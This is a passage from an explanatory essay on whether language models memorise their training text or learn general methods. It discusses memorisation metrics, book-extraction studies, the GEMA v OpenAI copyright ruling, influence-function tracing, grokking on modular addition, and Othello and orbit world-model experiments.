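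*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that whether overfitting is benign can change when the data no longer follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, even if the method stays the same. For networks in general, the essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes benign overfitting as a local distortion, in which the model departs from the general pattern near a memorised example but follows it elsewhere. This could be what happens when a language model gives the stock answer to an altered version of a famous brainteaser. It fails near the memorised puzzle, but its answers to less familiar problems may be unaffected.

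### Why rare cases require memorisation

Up to this point memorisation has been at best harmless. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that it is often necessary for the best accuracy on new cases. He measures how far a learner has memorised example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, by training it with and without that example:

memorisation of i = P(model trained on all the data answers yᵢ) − P(model trained without i answers yᵢ)

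If the model labels a photograph correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time otherwise, the score is 0.75.

Feldman's argument depends on the "long tail" of real data, in which a few kinds of case are common and a great many are rare. A collection of bird photographs may contain thousands of sparrows and a single picture of an unusual bird. That bird might be a freak that will never turn up again, so memorising its label is useless. Or it might belong to a species that makes up about one in n of all birds, where n is the number of training pictures, and memorising the label will help identify later birds of that species. One picture isn't enough to distinguish these cases. A learner that doesn't memorise such pictures therefore loses accuracy on the rare species, and a long-tailed collection contains many of them.

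Feldman considers 50,000 samples drawn from 50,000 kinds of case, where the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the samples are the only one of their kind. A learner that doesn't fit these samples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner, which is about 15% with ten equally common labels.

Experiments on images and text have supported the theory. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) is, by its own account, the first empirical test of it on language tasks. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that such results may not hold for more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised items may also be useful in combination.

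The argument applies where the learner can't work out the label from its other examples. For instance, a model has to memorise a minor poet's date of birth to answer questions about it. A model that has learned the multiplication procedure gains nothing by storing the product of two particular numbers. We would therefore expect a good learner to memorise a lot, so a large amount of memorised material in a language model is little evidence of whether it also has general methods.

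### The claim that models only interpolate

In the strict geometric sense, interpolation means that a new case falls inside the convex hull of the training cases, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued in 2021 that this almost never happens when the data have many dimensions. If points are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points. For 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion points, and a small photograph has thousands of dimensions. Balestriero and his co-authors also found that new images almost always fell outside the hull, even when the images were represented by features from trained networks instead of raw pixels.

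So in the strict sense the claim is usually false. But this doesn't show that models have learned general methods, because a nearest-neighbour rule, which only looks up the closest training example, would also work almost entirely outside the hull on the same photographs.

People who say that models only interpolate usually mean, more loosely, that models do well on cases near their training data. This claim depends on what "near" means. "3,704 × 4,815" differs by one character from "3,704 + 4,815" but needs a completely different answer. The same multiplication written out in French words shares almost no characters with the original but has the same answer. The claim is testable if "near" means similar wording, and a model that handles the French version is evidence against it. But if "near" means that the same method solves both problems, a model that interpolates between near cases has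 learned the method.

### Domingos's theorem

In 2020 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos proved a result that seems to favour the retrieval view. He showed that if gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the parameters in small enough steps, the trained model's output for a new input x is approximately

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here f₀ is the model before training, the sum runs over all training examples xᵢ, and aᵢ reflects how strongly the model's error on xᵢ affected the parameters during training. K(x, xᵢ) measures how similar the new input x is to xᵢ. Domingos concluded that deep networks in effect store their training examples and compare new cases with them.

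The formula comes from adding up the training steps. At each step, every training example nudges the parameters in the direction that would improve the output for that example. The nudge also changes the output for x, to the extent that both outputs depend on the same parameters in the same way. K is this shared dependence, added up over all of training.

A model with one parameter shows that comparing an input with training examples can be very different from retrieving them. The model is f(x) = wx, with w starting at zero, and its training examples are 1 → 2, 2 → 4 and 3 → 6. Training brings w to 2, so the model answers 200 when x is 100. The theorem applies, and this answer is a weighted comparison with the three examples. But the similarity of two inputs is proportional to their product, so the example 3 counts as far more similar to 100 than to 2. The model has learned to double numbers,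 including numbers far outside its training range.

In a large network, K depends on what the network has learned. If it has learned to use the same parameters for all multiplications, all multiplications are similar in the theorem's sense, even if they look different. The weights aᵢ can also vary with the new input, so the comparison is less like looking something up in a fixed store. The theorem covers gradient-trained models that calculate as well as those that look things up, so it doesn't show which of the two a language model is doing.

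### Prediction as compression

Any model that predicts text can also compress it. Arithmetic coding uses about −log₂ p bits to encode a token to which the model gave probability p. This is also the training loss for that token, measured in bits. A receiver with the same model can decode the text. The expected code length per token is therefore about the model's average loss, so training a model to predict better is the same as training it to compress better.

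This gives a way to separate general knowledge from memorised detail when the experimenter knows the true pattern. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, invented a language with 60 words in six categories of ten. Each sentence has six words, one from each category, in one of two permitted orders. A model that knows nothing needs 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits per sentence. One that knows only the grammar chooses among two million sentences and needs 20.93 bits. If a model encodes its training sentences in fewer bits than that, it must have memorised something about them. Wang and colleagues found that small language models first approached 20.93 bits on familiar and unfamiliar sentences together. With much longer training, the larger ones went below it on the familiar sentences and got worse on the unfamiliar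 ones, so in this case the overfitting was not benign. (The opposite order, in which a network memorises first and generalises much later, also occurs and is known as grokking.)

Nobody knows the true distribution of web text, but a model's size limits how much it can store. Imagine a model with 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each, or 1.6 trillion bits, trained on 10 trillion tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. If every token were treated as equally likely, encoding the text would take 16.6 bits per token. If training reduces this to 3 bits, the model shortens the encoding of the training text by 136 trillion bits, 85 times its own size. Experiments put usable storage well below 16 bits per parameter, but even at the full 16 bits the model couldn't achieve this by storing unrelated facts one by one, so it must be exploiting regularities in the text.

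Those regularities need not be deep. They include word frequencies, stock phrases, grammar and passages that appear thousands of times on the web. A model could save most of those bits without learning to multiply.

Compression also leads to a guarantee that takes account of what a network has learned. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses a bound of this form, for errors between 0 and 1:

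true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

K is roughly the number of bits in the compressed file of the trained model, under a coding scheme chosen in advance. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. A network that has memorised random labels won't compress far, so the bound gives no useful guarantee, but the same network trained on true labels may compress well. Wilson concludes that explaining why networks generalise never required a new theory. But with a million examples, the bound guarantees a true error within 5 percentage points of the training error only if the whole model compresses to about 7,200 bits, less than a kilobyte.

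### What theory cannot settle about a particular model

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that explanations like Wilson's rest on an assumption about the world. Training tends to find models that are simple in some sense, such as having a small norm or a short description, and researchers present this as a version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. But whether one model is simpler than another depends on the language used to describe it, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem showing that simpler individual models generalise better regardless of the data. They grant that compression bounds apply to individual models, but the bounds are tight only if some model that fits the data also compresses well. Both sides seem right. Wilson's bound applies to any trained model that someone compresses, whatever makes it compressible, but it does not explain why models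 that compress well can fit real images and text.

Researchers can't always tell how well a model will generalise from the model and its training data either. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) proves that, for smallest-norm linear models, a broad class of error bounds computed from the model and the sample must greatly overestimate the error for some sources of data. Classical theory is also hard to apply to language models because it treats training examples as independent draws from one source. Gan, Ren and colleagues note in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) that web text doesn't fit that assumption. Wilson cites bounds that allow for dependence between tokens, but these still concern average performance on text like the training text.

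The disagreement between Kambhampati and Amodei is largely about text that is unlike the training text. Suppose one model multiplies by the school procedure, while another has stored every commonly written product and guesses at the rest. If 999 out of 1,000 test questions use common products, the two models' scores will differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so a bound on average error can hardly distinguish them. To tell them apart, someone has to find out what the training text contained and ask questions it does not answer.

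## Comparing what models say with the text they were trained on

Researchers can measure how much of its training text a model has memorized, or start from one of its answers and look for the training passages that the answer depends on. Both methods work best with access to the training data, which the companies behind the most capable models keep secret. Most of the evidence therefore comes from smaller models that researchers can download, some with their full training data.

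### Stored text and predictable text

The usual test for stored text splits a passage from the training data in two. The researcher gives the model the first part, called the prefix, and checks whether the model continues with the true second part, the suffix. If it does, the passage counts as extractable memorisation. A model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so a more informative version of the test calculates how likely the exact suffix is:

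P(suffix | prefix) = P(1st token | prefix) × P(2nd token | prefix and 1st token) × …

This product is normally tiny. Even if a model gave every correct token a probability of 90%, the probability of a 50-token suffix would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Ordinary prose has many points where several words would fit, so a model that has not stored a passage should give its suffix a far lower probability than that.

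Some text, though, is easy to continue for anyone who knows the language. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example of "The murder was committed by" followed by "John Doe". A model may give "John Doe" a high probability just because it is a common placeholder name, even if that exact sentence was in the training data. If such continuations counted as memorisation, a model that had learned only general patterns would seem to have memorised a great deal.

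Counterfactual memorisation avoids this problem by applying Feldman's with-and-without comparison to passages of text. It measures how much better a model does on a passage than an otherwise identical model trained without that passage. Both models would continue with "John Doe", so the difference would be close to zero. But this method requires extra training runs for every passage, which is too expensive for a large model.

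The prior-aware metric is a cheap substitute that needs only one trained model. A passage counts as memorised if its suffix is likely after its own prefix and also much more likely there than elsewhere:

P(suffix | prefix) > m and P(suffix | prefix) / P(suffix) > n

Tiwari and colleagues estimate P(suffix) by averaging the suffix's probability after 5,000 random prefixes from the training data. They set the threshold n by looking at phrases that any language model can easily predict. A passage ending in "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" has a ratio of only 3, while one ending in "misguided members of the Autonomie Club" has a ratio of 3,358.

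In the largest models Tiwari and colleagues tested, between 55% and 90% of the passages that the simple extraction test counted as memorised failed the stricter test. The share was highest when the suffix was just a name. Even among passages known to occur only once in the training data, about 40% had common continuations. These shares depend on where n is set. Tiwari and colleagues could compare their metric with real counterfactual memorisation only in small models, where the two measures had a correlation of 0.71 across 50 passages.

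A common continuation still comes from the training data. A model knows the name Leon Jaworski only because several documents contained it. So the prior-aware metric separates text tied to one passage from text absorbed from many, but not recall from reasoning. It would also mistake calculation for memorisation. Suppose the training data contained the line "3,704 × 4,815 = 17,834,760". That product is very unlikely after a random prefix, so the metric would count the line as memorised even if the model had multiplied the numbers. An otherwise identical model trained without the line would reveal the mistake by still getting the product right.

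### Books that models have memorised

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used for training. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, each time prompting the model with 50 tokens and calculating the probability that it would continue with the exact next 50. They counted those next 50 tokens as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

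Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the most. Suffixes that it would produce at least half the time covered 43% of the first Harry Potter novel, and those it would produce at least once in a hundred attempts covered 91%. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, the two figures were 0.12% and 0.38%. The researchers also got the model to output almost the whole Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, starting from only its first few words.

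These differences don't show up in averages. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*, probably because excerpts and quotations from famous books are repeated all over the web. Being in the training data was not enough for a book to be memorised, since Pythia 12B, a smaller model that also trained on Books3, had memorised less than half a percent of the Harry Potter novel by the same once-in-a-hundred standard.

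To check whether a model could produce such passages by luck or by good general prediction, the researchers also ran the test on books published in 2025, after Llama's training data had been collected. In one of these novels, no suffix had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion, apart from those in the copyright notice and popular quotations. Predictability therefore cannot explain the Harry Potter result. It probably explains more of Tiwari and colleagues' results, because their passages came from general web text and many ended in well-known names.

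Cooper and colleagues regard their figures as lower limits. Longer prefixes revealed more memorised text, although the gains levelled off and large parts of some books never appeared. Researchers have also recovered training text from commercial models, which are harder to study because outsiders usually see only their output.

### GEMA v OpenAI

Whether models store texts is also a legal question. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that both sides accepted that OpenAI had used the lyrics to train its models. When users simply asked for the lyrics to one of the songs, ChatGPT produced large parts of them almost unchanged. OpenAI argued that its models do not store specific texts and only reflect statistical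 patterns in the training data as a whole.

On 11 November 2025 the Munich court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that their parameters were a reproduction of the lyrics, even if the lyrics were stored as probability values, as Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* explains. The court's method resembled an extraction test. It compared the chatbot's output with the original lyrics and inferred memorisation from the match, according to BananaIP's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability*.

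OpenAI appealed and says the court misunderstood how the models work, Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026) reported in April. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reported at the end of July that the same court had found Suno, an AI music company, liable for damages. In that case the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which loses some detail but is still a copy, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). A British court had taken the opposite view in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI.

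OpenAI's and the court's descriptions of what is inside a model are compatible. If a statistical pattern gives almost every next word of a song a probability close to one, the pattern contains the song. But the evidence concerned nine popular songs, whose lyrics were probably on many web pages, so the ruling does not show how much a model retains of a page that appeared once in the training data.

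### How much a model can hold

Extraction brings out only the text that a particular prefix happens to trigger. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, instead measured a model's total capacity, using training data from which there was nothing general to learn. They trained small models on random strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token independently from a vocabulary of 2,048. A model that has never seen a given string needs log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits to encode each token, or 704 bits for the whole string. As with the invented language in the previous section, any saving on that must come from memorisation:

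memorised bits = 704 × number of strings − bits the trained model needs for them

As the researchers added strings, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at a limit roughly proportional to the number of parameters, about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 35,000 complete strings. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits per parameter raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

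For real text, which has no such exact baseline, Morris and colleagues used a second model, trained on much more text, to stand in for general knowledge of the language. If this reference model encodes a passage in 200 bits and the model under test needs only 150, the 50-bit difference counts as memorisation. If the model under test needs 220 bits, the measure records no memorisation. By this measure, models memorised more as their training set grew, until they reached their capacity. With still more data, memorisation fell and predictions on new text improved. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store passages one by one has to save space by using patterns the passages share.

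Extraction changed in the same way. Once the training set was large enough and free of duplicates, models completed passages from it hardly more often than passages they had never seen. The remaining successes therefore occurred because the passages were predictable.

At the estimated 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters would hold 252 billion bits, or 31.5 GB. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, at four bytes each, takes up 60 TB, about 1,900 times as much. This comparison exaggerates the gap because text compresses well. But even if general knowledge of the language reduces each token to 3 bits, the training set takes up 5.6 TB, about 180 times the model's capacity. Spread evenly across the training set, that capacity is about one bit for every 60 tokens, which is far too little to store the text word for word, or even a separate rough summary of each passage.

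But popular text would fit easily. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, so 31.5 GB could hold some 116,000 books of that length even without compression. A passage that appears in thousands of documents needs storing only once. A sceptic can therefore still argue that models answer common questions from stored text, but not that a stored copy of all their training text explains everything they do.

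The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from models with at most 20 million parameters that memorised random strings. The model in the example is 3,500 times larger, so applying the figure to it is an assumption. The figure also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives about 0.8 bits per parameter for models that memorised random labels, and Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits. But even if the model could use all 16 bits of each parameter for storage, it would hold only 140 GB, which is still too little to store its training text wholesale.

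Morris and colleagues also tried to guess from a model's loss on a passage whether it was trained on that passage. This worked well for models with little training data and became harder as the data grew. They predict that for models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, such guesses are no better than chance for the average passage. Experiments with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters roughly matched their formula. The model in the example was trained on over 200 tokens per parameter, so this test should not be able to detect a typical passage from its training data.

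### Matching the wording of an answer

The second approach starts from an answer and looks for its sources. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a search tool for OLMo, a family of models whose full training data are public. The tool finds long, distinctive sequences of words that appear in both an answer and the 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, and shows the documents that contain them. For example, when OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool traced the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

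OLMo also solved a problem from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. In one step, it calculated that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, and the tool found the same line, symbol for symbol, in the data from the last stage of training. The calculation is standard, and a model that worked it out would write it in the same notation, so the match does not show that OLMo recalled the line. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer.

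A lack of matches is also weak evidence. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the matching sequence. The tool still did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable, but it often failed to rank the true source first for longer snippets. Exact matching would likewise miss a model's paraphrase of a stored text.

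This limits what researchers can conclude from low overlap. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model's answers to moral questions in several languages. In every language, the answers shared little exact wording with the training data. Only about 1% of the matching tokens were in the decision, though the decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning before it. The model evidently wasn't reciting long passages, but it could have been following familiar arguments in different words.

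### Estimating which documents matter

Influence functions come closer to measuring cause. They estimate how an answer would change if a particular document had counted for slightly more or less in training. The exact way to find out would be to remove the document and train the model again. Influence functions replace this with a calculation on the model that already exists:

influence of document x on the answer = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

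L(x) is the model's loss on the document, and ∇L(x) describes how that loss changes as each parameter changes. Training on the document moves the parameters in the direction that lowers this loss, hence the minus sign. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on all the training data rises when the parameters move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse makes the movement small in directions where that loss rises sharply. f is the log-probability of the answer, and ∇f converts the movement of the parameters into a change in that log-probability.

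For the loaf of bread from the previous section, suppose a model's only parameter, w, is the average price on 100 receipts, and one receipt is 3 pence above that average. If the loss on a receipt with price y is ½(w − y)², then H is 1 and the receipt's influence on w is 3 pence. Each receipt has a weight of one hundredth, so by the formula, removing this one should lower w by 0.03 pence. Averaging the other 99 receipts gives a drop of 0.0303 pence, so the shortcut is very accurate here.

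H is far too large to compute exactly in a model with billions of parameters. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, approximated H by treating layers as independent and ignoring some of the parameters. To check the method, they removed the most influential documents from a smaller set of training data and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

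They then studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked five million pretraining documents (2.5 billion tokens) by how much they influenced each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. One factual question was how tall the world's tallest mountain is. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and simple equations.

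For 55% of the factual questions put to the smaller model, Ruis and colleagues found the answer in one of the 500 most influential documents. The figure was 30% for the larger model, which was asked more obscure questions. For the reasoning questions, they found the answer among the top 500 only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did contain documents with a step of the calculation, but these were not among the most influential.

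The documents that influenced answers to reasoning questions tended to show how to solve that kind of problem. Formulas or program code for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence answers to others with different numbers. Most factual questions had no such overlap, and neither did most control questions that resembled the reasoning questions but needed no calculation.

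This is good evidence that the models had learned procedures for these tasks and were not looking up complete solutions. It is weaker evidence that they calculated every step. A fact such as 3 × 7 = 21 appears in so many documents that a model could recall it without any one of them having much influence. People also recall such products and still need a procedure to combine them.

The procedures were also narrow, since documents that influenced one type of reasoning question usually did not influence another type in a similar way. The models may therefore have learned several separate methods. Correctly applying a retrieved method to new numbers is more than blending stored solutions, though Kambhampati could accept these findings and say that the models retrieve methods instead of the answers he had expected.

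Ruis and colleagues also consider whether the models might depend on rare documents that were missing from the sample, which would mean the documents that looked influential were relatively unimportant. They consider this unlikely because the top documents were so clearly relevant and the sums so simple. Unexpectedly, the top documents accounted for a greater share of the total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones in the larger model, though a model that draws on general knowledge should depend on a broader set. They think this may be noise, or that a fact has to appear many times in the training data for a model to memorise it.

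### Frequent and rare wording

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, used counting instead of influence functions, which let them search the whole training set. They paired phrases from test questions with related phrases from the correct answers. For each pair, they estimated from the training data how often the answer phrase appears in documents that contain the question phrase:

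P(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents with both phrases / occurrences of the question phrase

Distributional memorisation is the rank correlation between the probability a model gives to an answer phrase and how frequent that phrase was in its training data. It is high if the model favours whatever was most frequent.

The models came from the Pythia family, with up to 12 billion parameters, and were trained on about 207 billion tokens. The correlation was strongest for trivia questions, weaker for MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge), and not statistically significant for translation. Larger models did better at all the tasks, but their correlation with the training data rose only for trivia. This fits Ruis and colleagues' finding that models answer factual and reasoning questions differently.

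Wang and colleagues define generalisation as a lack of this correlation, but a model that guessed at random would also be uncorrelated with its training data. This weakness is most serious for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where a low correlation is poor evidence that models can reason. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems, so the researchers had to score how closely the models' written steps resembled the correct ones.

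How often a question's wording appears in the training data can affect a model's accuracy, even when the question stays the same. In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) studied four OLMo and Pythia models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They scored test questions by how often the questions' seven-token sequences occurred in the training data. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, differed by up to 20% between questions with popular and unpopular wording. The difference was small on grammar tests.

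The researchers then replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms, which were usually less common. OLMo 7B's accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on PIQA, and from 95% to 83% on a grammar test of whether words such as "this" and "these" agree with their nouns. Guessing would give 50% on both tests, so the model lost about half its margin over guessing on PIQA and about a quarter on the grammar test.

A reader who understood the questions should cope with most synonyms, so these results suggest that small models depend heavily on familiar wording. But some of the drop may have other causes, since automatic replacement can produce awkward sentences or change their meaning. The evidence that the meaning survived comes partly from another small language model, which approved about 95% of a sample. People also find rare words harder, so testing them on the altered questions would show how large a drop is normal.

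Ruzzetti and colleagues also ran extraction tests to check whether the models had memorised the questions, but the results did not predict which ones a model would answer correctly. Familiar wording therefore helped even where the models had not memorised the question.

A frequency effect alone is consistent with either side of the dispute. Wang and colleagues found that the larger models generally did better on all four kinds of task when the training data contained more relevant phrase pairs, but they note that better generalisation from more examples would also produce this result. A student who has practised a hundred slope problems will usually beat one who has practised ten, whether by memorising the solutions or by understanding the method.

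In Wang and colleagues' study, larger models relied more on frequency in the training data for trivia and less for other tasks. In Ruis and colleagues' study, models relied less on individual documents for reasoning than for facts, and this difference was greater in the larger model. Both trends suggest that as models grow, they recall more facts and depend less on particular texts when they reason. However, the largest model in these tracing studies had 35 billion parameters, and none of the studies covered a current reasoning model.

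## Experiments that control what a model is trained on

The tracing studies had to search training data that other people had collected, and could miss relevant documents. Researchers who write the training data themselves avoid this problem. If they never show a network a particular sum, the network can't have stored the answer.

One way to control what a model is trained on is to train a new network from scratch on artificial data. This gives complete control, but usually means a tiny network and a single task. Another is to train an existing language model further on invented facts, such as the name of a film director who does not exist. This works with larger models, but they still have what they learned from the web. Experiments on small networks can show what a training method is able to produce, but not that it produced the same thing in a commercial model.

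### A network that learns to add

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add modulo 113, which is like adding on a clock with 113 hours. On such a clock, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 57 comes after 56.

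The network soon got every training sum right but still did badly on sums it had not seen. Anyone who had stopped the experiment there would have concluded that it could only memorise. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. This is called grokking. *Do machine learning models memorize or generalize?* reports that researchers first saw it in 2021, also in tiny models on toy tasks.

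Nanda and colleagues examined the network's parameters and worked out how it added. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. If k is 1, the 113 numbers are evenly spaced around a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and an angle that reaches a full turn starts again from zero, just as the sum does at 113.

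The network has only the cosines and sines of the two angles, so it multiplies these to get the cosine and sine of their sum:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

The score is 1 if c is the right answer and lower otherwise. With a single value of k, some wrong answers score very close to 1. When k is 14, for instance, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores about 1.4.

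Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies made its predictions much worse, while keeping only those five cut the loss by 70%. A table of stored sums would not depend on five frequencies in this way, so the network was calculating the sums.

Although accuracy jumped, the method behind it developed gradually. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised answers. Over the next 8,000 it built up the trigonometric method, while its loss on unseen sums hardly changed. It then discarded the memorised answers, and its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply. Weight decay drove it to discard them. This common technique shrinks all the parameters slightly at every training step, which favours solutions that work with small parameters. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never grokked.

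The delay in grokking also depended on a shortage of data. When Nanda and colleagues trained the network on enough of the sums, it improved at the same time on those it had seen and those it hadn't. Language models train on vast amounts of text, so grokking is a poor reason to expect a model that only recites something today to understand it after more training on the same text.

The network's generalisation was also narrow. It filled in missing entries in a table whose rows and columns it had already seen, and it could not take the number 113 as an input. Other networks may solve the same task differently, since *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can lead to different mechanisms. But the experiment refutes the claim that this kind of training can only store examples. Theorists have since begun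 to explain why the training works, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses how the sines and cosines emerge from random starting values in a two-layer network.

### Othello from move lists

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so whether a move is legal depends on the colours of discs elsewhere on the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the list of squares played, not the board or the rules.

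On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a version on no games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on test games was only 0.02%. Different orders of play can lead to the same board, so this version's training data may have included some of the test positions, but it can't have memorised the sequences of moves.

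Li and colleagues used probes to test whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. The best probe judged whether each square was black, white or empty, and was wrong on 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong on about 26% when applied to an untrained network.

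A probe may pick up information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also altered the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed. If the network used this information, its predictions should switch to the moves legal on the altered board. They did, with an average of 0.12 wrong moves per position, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had stayed the same. This worked even for boards that could never occur in a real game. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that the network's encoding was simpler than Li and colleagues had thought, because it recorded each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, not as black or white.

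Researchers often call such a representation a world model. The working definition in *MetaOthello* (2026) is an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process that produced the data. Li and colleagues' network comes very close to meeting it.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test of whether a network trained on Othello relies on the board when it learns something new. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few labelled games, and checked which labels it predicted for other games. A network that relies on the board should predict the same label for two games that reach the same board, and should often predict different labels for games that reach different boards.

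A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so the training had improved neither score. The trained networks tended to confuse boards on which the same moves were legal. When Vafa and colleagues trained one network to reproduce the whole board, the board it produced often had some squares wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real board.

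These findings are compatible with Li and colleagues' results. The original training rewarded only legal moves, and the networks learned as much about the board as they needed to make them. A network can contain information about the board and use it to choose moves without relying on that information when it learns its next task.

### Planetary orbits

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment tested whether a network that learns to predict planets' orbits also learns Newton's law of gravity. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses and could predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that grows with the two masses and shrinks with the square of the distance between them, F ∝ m₁m₂/r². His law also covers problems that Kepler's ellipses do not.

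Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation that predictions account for, so 1 is a perfect score. The researchers then trained the network further to output the force on each planet, which should be easy if it already uses forces to predict positions. For orbits in our own solar system, its force predictions were poor even after it had been trained on 1% of the true values.

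To find out what law the network was following, Vafa and colleagues trained it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best matched its outputs. Across five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force depended only on cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and not on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when they ran it on a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

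Near-perfect prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the law behind the data. But the network predicted orbits in solar systems it had never seen, so the experiment doesn't show that it had only stored orbits. It may have learned a general method for continuing orbits that doesn't involve forces.

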